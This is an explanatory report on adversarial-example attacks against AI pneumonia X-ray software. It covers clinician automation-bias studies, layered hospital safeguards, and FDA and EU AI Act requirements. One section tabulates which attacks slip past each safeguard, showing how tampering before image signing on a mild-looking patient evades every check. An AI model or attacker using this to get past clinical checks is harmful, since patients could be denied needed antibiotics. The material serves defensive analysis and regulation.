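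In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record a provisional reading before seeing them. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who read first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small enough that chance could explain them. If they are real, reading first would improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. But the AI is always wrong about a patient whose X-ray has been successfully attacked, so reading first is more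 useful as a protection against attacks than as a way to improve everyday accuracy.

Radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the AI's answers took no longer than the other group, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. After seeing the AI's answers, they revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Revising so rarely helps when the AI is wrong, but it loses much of the AI's benefit when it is right.

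In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases, and compared answering before a language model with answering after it. The clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice.

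The same trial shows that the model also has to answer independently of the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first and the model could see the answer, but only 3% of the time when the model went first. A model that repeats the clinician's view adds no independent check, so the software should keep each answer hidden until both are complete.

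This separation is easy to lose in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in their list of cases before they opened the images, and that some chose their viewing software according to the tag.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three methods of this type failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. But clinicians don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI as when it came from a person.

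### Finding and correcting the errors that remain

Logs let investigators distinguish an attack from an ordinary error. A useful log contains the image's hash, the model version, the recommendation, the clinician's own reading and the final decision. The hospital should store it where no one with the ability to alter images can change it. Logging can shorten a series of attacks, though it doesn't prevent the initial harm.

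The radiologists in Bernstein's study raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. They may have been reluctant to leave a record of disagreeing with it. A hospital can reduce this pressure by keeping the security log separate from the patient's record and using it to investigate the software rather than to judge clinicians.

Clinicians also need a quick way to report an answer that doesn't fit the patient. Someone then has to compare the file the model read with the scanner's original and, if necessary, take a new X-ray. A single report is weak evidence of an attack because ordinary errors are common, but several involving the same device or member of staff deserve investigation. Reporting depends on someone noticing the error, and checking each report takes staff time.

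Follow-up works even if nobody suspects an attack. Within two days of the visit, a clinic could call or re-examine every patient it sent home without antibiotics. This reduces P(persist) whether the mistake came from an attacker, the model or the doctor. Follow-up takes staff time and comes too late for a patient who deteriorates within hours.

A hospital that suspects tampering has to be able to switch the model off without stopping care. Eichelberg and colleagues cite advice that hospitals practise recovering their systems from backups. Staff who use pneumonia software should also practise working from the radiologist's report, which takes longer to arrive. An urgent care clinic with no radiologist needs an arrangement with one elsewhere. Without a workable alternative, staff may keep using a system they no longer trust.

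### One X-ray through the layers

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman has bacterial pneumonia. Her X-ray shows a clear shadow in one lung, her oxygen level is low, and both blood measurements are raised. The three-class model would normally give a 92% probability of bacterial pneumonia and recommend antibiotics. If someone adds invisible noise to the X-ray, the model gives a 95% probability of viral pneumonia and recommends supportive care.

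If the attacker altered the X-ray after the scanner signed it, the signature check fails and the model never reads the image. If the attacker altered it before signing, the image passes. The system then accepts the model's diagnosis, because it refers only cases with less than 90% confidence. The doctor has already recorded a reading of "pneumonia", which doesn't contradict the model's "viral pneumonia". The rule on oxygen and blood results then blocks the recommendation, because the software may not withhold antibiotics from a patient with these results. A doctor reviews the case and can start treatment.

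The table compares this attack with three others. It assumes that the attacker always pushes the model's confidence above 90%.

| Attack | Signature check | Confidence rule | Oxygen and blood rule | Doctor's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered after signing, answer "viral" | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Altered before signing, answer "viral" | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
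| Altered before signing, answer "normal" | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Altered before signing, answer "viral", patient's results look mild | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

An attack can thus pass every layer if it happens before signing, produces the answer "viral" and targets a patient whose other results look mild. Follow-up is then the main protection. Many patients with mild results are less ill, which leaves more time to correct the error, but this isn't true of everyone. Falsifying the results of a severely ill patient is more dangerous, but it requires access to a second system, and anyone at the bedside can measure the patient's oxygen level again.

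An attacker's freedom to choose also makes it misleading to multiply average failure rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the signature check misses 10% of attacks, the oxygen and blood rule misses 30%, the doctor misses 90% and follow-up misses 40%. If these failures were independent, the share of attacks that got past all four would be

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.1%

If an attacker alters the image before signing and picks a patient with mild results, the signature check and the oxygen and blood rule both fail every time. The share then rises to 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

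### Delay and alarm fatigue

Every additional check can delay treatment or interrupt a clinician, and clinicians who see many false alarms learn to ignore them. Suppose a clinic uses five checks, each of which raises a false alarm for 3% of patients. If the false alarms are independent, about 14% of patients (1 − 0.97⁵) will set off at least one. A clinic that X-rays 50 patients a day, once each, would then have false alarms for about seven of them. If attackers altered one X-ray in 10,000, the clinic would face about one attack every 200 days, and about 1,400 patients would set off false alarms in that time.

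AI and radiologists disagree even more often in real comparisons. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used software to search 25,104 chest X-rays for findings missing from the radiologists' reports. The software flagged 5,289 X-rays (21.1%), but further review confirmed a clinically relevant omission in only 35, or one for every 151 flagged. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports that AI and the original reports disagreed on 546 of 650 scans, but the radiologist who reviewed the disagreements agreed with the original reports in all but two.

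The first review in Topff's study took about three seconds per flag and less than five hours in total, so the workload was manageable. But a reviewer who rejects 99% of flags at that speed might also reject a real problem, and the study had no independent way to count such mistakes. The software looked only for findings missing from the report. If an attack hid pneumonia from the model, the pneumonia would appear in the report but not in the model's answer, so a hospital would also have to check for findings that appear only in the report.

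Time pressure may make wrong advice more harmful. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but concluded that it made the bias more severe. A check that leaves clinicians less time for each patient could therefore lose some of its benefit.

The objection is weakest for signatures, query limits and dose limits, which run automatically and should rarely interrupt anyone once they work properly. It is stronger for cross-checks that a person must resolve. A hospital can reduce that burden by raising an alarm only when the disagreement would change the treatment. In the three-class example, raised blood results needn't trigger an alarm if the software already recommends antibiotics.

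A check does not have to delay treatment. If a severely ill patient's X-ray and blood results conflict, the doctor can give the first dose of antibiotics while someone investigates. An attacker could exploit this to trigger an unnecessary dose, but one dose is usually much less dangerous than untreated bacterial pneumonia.

Cross-checks and follow-up also catch ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than attacks. In the French hospital, a warning about raised blood results might have helped clinicians find some of the missed pneumonias sooner. A hospital can therefore justify these checks even if nobody attacks its model, provided the alarms are rare enough that clinicians keep reading them.

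## What regulators require

Hospitals can introduce most of these safeguards themselves, but the manufacturer decides how to train and test the model. Regulators influence those decisions through laws and nonbinding guidance. In the United States, adversarial examples appear in draft guidance but not in the law on device security. The European Union's AI Act covers them explicitly, but that part of the Act won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

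### The US law on networked devices

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as medical devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts even a USB port as an ability to connect, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's cybersecurity guidance by the consultancy Innolitics. A medical device that receives X-rays over a hospital network would almost certainly qualify as a cyber device.

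A company that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

1. It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
2. It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches. Patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks must come as soon as possible.
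3. It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

Failure to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under federal law. The duties apply to applications submitted since March 29, 2023. They apply to an older device only if its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

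Section 524B doesn't mention machine learning, adversarial examples or robustness tests. The word "vulnerabilities" is broad enough to include a model's sensitivity to calculated noise, but the duty to release patches suits ordinary software better. Developers can correct a faulty line of code, but they know only how to reduce a model's sensitivity to attack, not how to remove it. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that signed images and strict access rights provide enough assurance without a more robust model.

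The law also leaves open whether the bill of materials must list a public neural network that the manufacturer used as a starting point. Hospitals would benefit from knowing which network was used, because attacks transfer more easily between models that started from the same one.

### What the FDA recommends

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the FDA's main guidance on the subject. The February 2026 version is final, but "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, not required. Its security objectives apply to devices containing AI. The guidance recommends fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or unexpected inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. The penetration test report should describe the testers' independence, methods and findings.

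FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January 2025, deals more directly with attacks on models. Its list of threats includes:

- data poisoning
- evasion, its term for attacks that use adversarial examples
- model inversion and theft, in which an attacker infers details from a model or copies it
- leakage of training data or patients' data
- deliberate manipulation that makes a model biased, overfitted or less accurate over time

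The draft advises manufacturers to consider adversarial training and strict input checks to defend against evasion. It calls for those who use adversarial training to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. But its minimum list of security tests includes only fuzz testing and penetration testing.

Fuzz testing with random changes is a poor way to find adversarial examples. In the linear pneumonia model, even the most damaging of a million random one-shade changes would almost certainly lower the patient's score by less than 0.1, whereas the calculated change lowered it by 3.94.

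Penetration testers could calculate such a change, but the draft doesn't specify how much they should know about the model or its defences. Under the draft, manufacturers should still explain why their tests suit the model's risks, so an FDA reviewer could object to a test that covered only passwords and network ports.

The draft also covers software that rejects poor-quality images, which can make a model look more accurate by discarding the hardest cases. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the software discards and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. The same check would suit systems that refer some cases instead of answering them. If a system answers 90 of 100 cases and gets 86 right, its accuracy is 96% on the cases it answers but 86% if the other 10 are counted as wrong.

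The draft is not final. The FDA labels it "Not for implementation", and the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in a page reviewed on October 22, 2026. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put the final version on the B-list, its lower-priority group, for the year that ended in September.

Manufacturers can also consult AAMI CR515:2025, an advisory report, like the FDA's guidance, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which develops standards for medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as detailed guidance on threat modelling for machine-learning devices, which means working out which attacks to plan for.

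### When software that recommends antibiotics escapes the rules

These requirements apply only to medical devices, and some software that advises doctors is not legally a device. Congress created this exemption in 2016 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), and the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026 (*Clinical Decision Support Software*).

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, sets out the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must work with accepted kinds of medical information, such as symptoms, some test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

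Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The table gives some of the agency's examples.

| What the software does | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
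| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infection | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnosis | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same, but analyses the image itself | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm | Regulates it as a device |

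A tool that reads an X-ray and recommends antibiotics is therefore a device, even if a doctor makes the final decision, so the three-class example clearly falls under the rules. ePNa's original design is harder to classify. It took its imaging findings from a radiologist's report and based its antibiotic recommendations largely on the patient's record, which resembles the examples that the FDA does not regulate. But it also alerted emergency staff to a possibly serious illness, and the agency is stricter about software used for urgent decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device.

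Whether the device rules apply to software depends on the kind of input it reads and the urgency of the decision, not on how easily someone could attack it. The rules might not cover a language model that reads only the patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic, even though a false note can mislead it.

A company might also sell the image model and the treatment rule as separate products. The image model would still be a device, but it's unclear from the FDA's examples how the agency would treat a rule that receives a diagnosis from an AI model instead of a radiologist. An attack on the image model would change the rule's recommendation, so testing the image model alone could miss the harm to treatment.

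### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. To address weaknesses specific to AI, developers must, "where appropriate", use technical measures to guard against, detect and respond to data poisoning, confidentiality attacks and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

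The Article is much more specific than section 524B, but it doesn't set a perturbation limit or say how often a defence must succeed. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which might not cover a technician or fraudulent clinic authorised to submit images. The later wording on adversarial examples has no such restriction, so regulators could still apply it to insiders.

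The word "robustness" may cause confusion because researchers use it more broadly than the EU AI Act does. Article 15 of the Act discusses robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use the word for resistance to both accidental and deliberate changes. A developer could therefore report good "robustness" on blurred X-rays without testing the model against attacks.

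Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but has no matching requirement for robustness. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and that users can expect. Neither Article specifies which attacks to test against or which unit of measurement to use, so two developers could report figures that hospitals could not compare.

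The EU AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the EU's medical device rules require an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess the device. The rules usually require this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The notified body can then check the AI requirements as part of the same assessment.

These requirements were due to apply to such products from August 2, 2027, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now gives August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I of the Act, which include the medical device rules. Until then, manufacturers still have to follow existing medical device law, which requires them to consider information security but doesn't mention adversarial examples.

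### What the rules leave out

None of these rules specifically requires a test by an adaptive attacker, and none requires evidence on how clinicians respond to deliberately wrong advice.

| Rule | Binding? | Adaptive attack on the model | Robustness figure | Clinicians' response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | No | Recommends penetration testing, with no set attack on the model | No set figure | No specific test |
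| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | No | Recommends penetration testing, with no set attack on the model | No set figure | Recommends reader studies, but not with deliberately wrong answers |
| EU AI Act | From August 2, 2028 for medical devices | Requires measures "where appropriate", with no set test | Requires a stated level, with no set measure | Requires design against over-reliance, with no set test |

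The reader studies come closest to filling the last gap, because they compare clinicians' performance with and without the device, and the model will make some mistakes during the study. But if it is right on 95% of 200 X-rays, only ten cases show what clinicians do when it is wrong. The draft's list of patient groups and conditions to analyse separately doesn't include those cases. Ordinary mistakes also tend to occur on difficult X-rays, whereas an attacker can make the model confidently wrong about an easy one.

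In the US, the FDA considers automation bias when deciding which software counts as a device. Faruq and Deoras describe this bias as a cause of two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA's fourth condition is whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, but a clinician may have that opportunity and still miss the error, as clinicians did with the heatmaps in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. In its draft, the FDA warns that explanations can significantly mislead users and recommends testing those explanations.

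### Flexible rules or fixed tests?

In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" to that evaluation. In its response to the FDA's proposal, the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and health systems, argues for flexibility.

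The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. This approach would allow stricter rules for a closed-loop system that orders drugs than for software that suggests a repeat X-ray.

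Its members would bear the cost of stricter tests, but there are also good technical reasons for flexibility. A compulsory pass mark for robustness could push manufacturers towards adversarial training, which would make models less accurate for ordinary patients to stop malicious attacks that nobody has yet documented in clinical use. Developers can also tune a model to withstand the specific attack used in a fixed test, but an adaptive attacker will use a different one.

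The argument for fixed tests is that words such as "appropriate" and "consider" let each manufacturer choose a test that its product will pass. The manufacturer of a model like the compressed malaria detector could report only results from the one-step attack, which makes the model look robust. Testing every product with a standard attack would expose such weaknesses with little effort and let hospitals compare products, although passing the test wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

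Regulators could require manufacturers to report how well their image models withstand attacks, without setting a minimum score. Each manufacturer would publish its model's results against the same standard attacks, and against an attack that independent testers had designed to get past that model's defences. The EU could build on Article 15 of its AI Act, which already requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Manufacturers could still rely on signatures or blood tests instead of a robust model, but hospitals would know how much depended on those safeguards.

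A manufacturer that already runs a reader study could, at fairly low cost, also test how often clinicians follow the model when it is wrong. If ten clinicians each read ten archived X-rays alongside deliberately wrong answers from the model, the 100 readings would give that rate to within about 10 percentage points. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because one clinician's readings tend to resemble each other. No patient would be at risk, since the X-rays would come from people whose treatment had finished.
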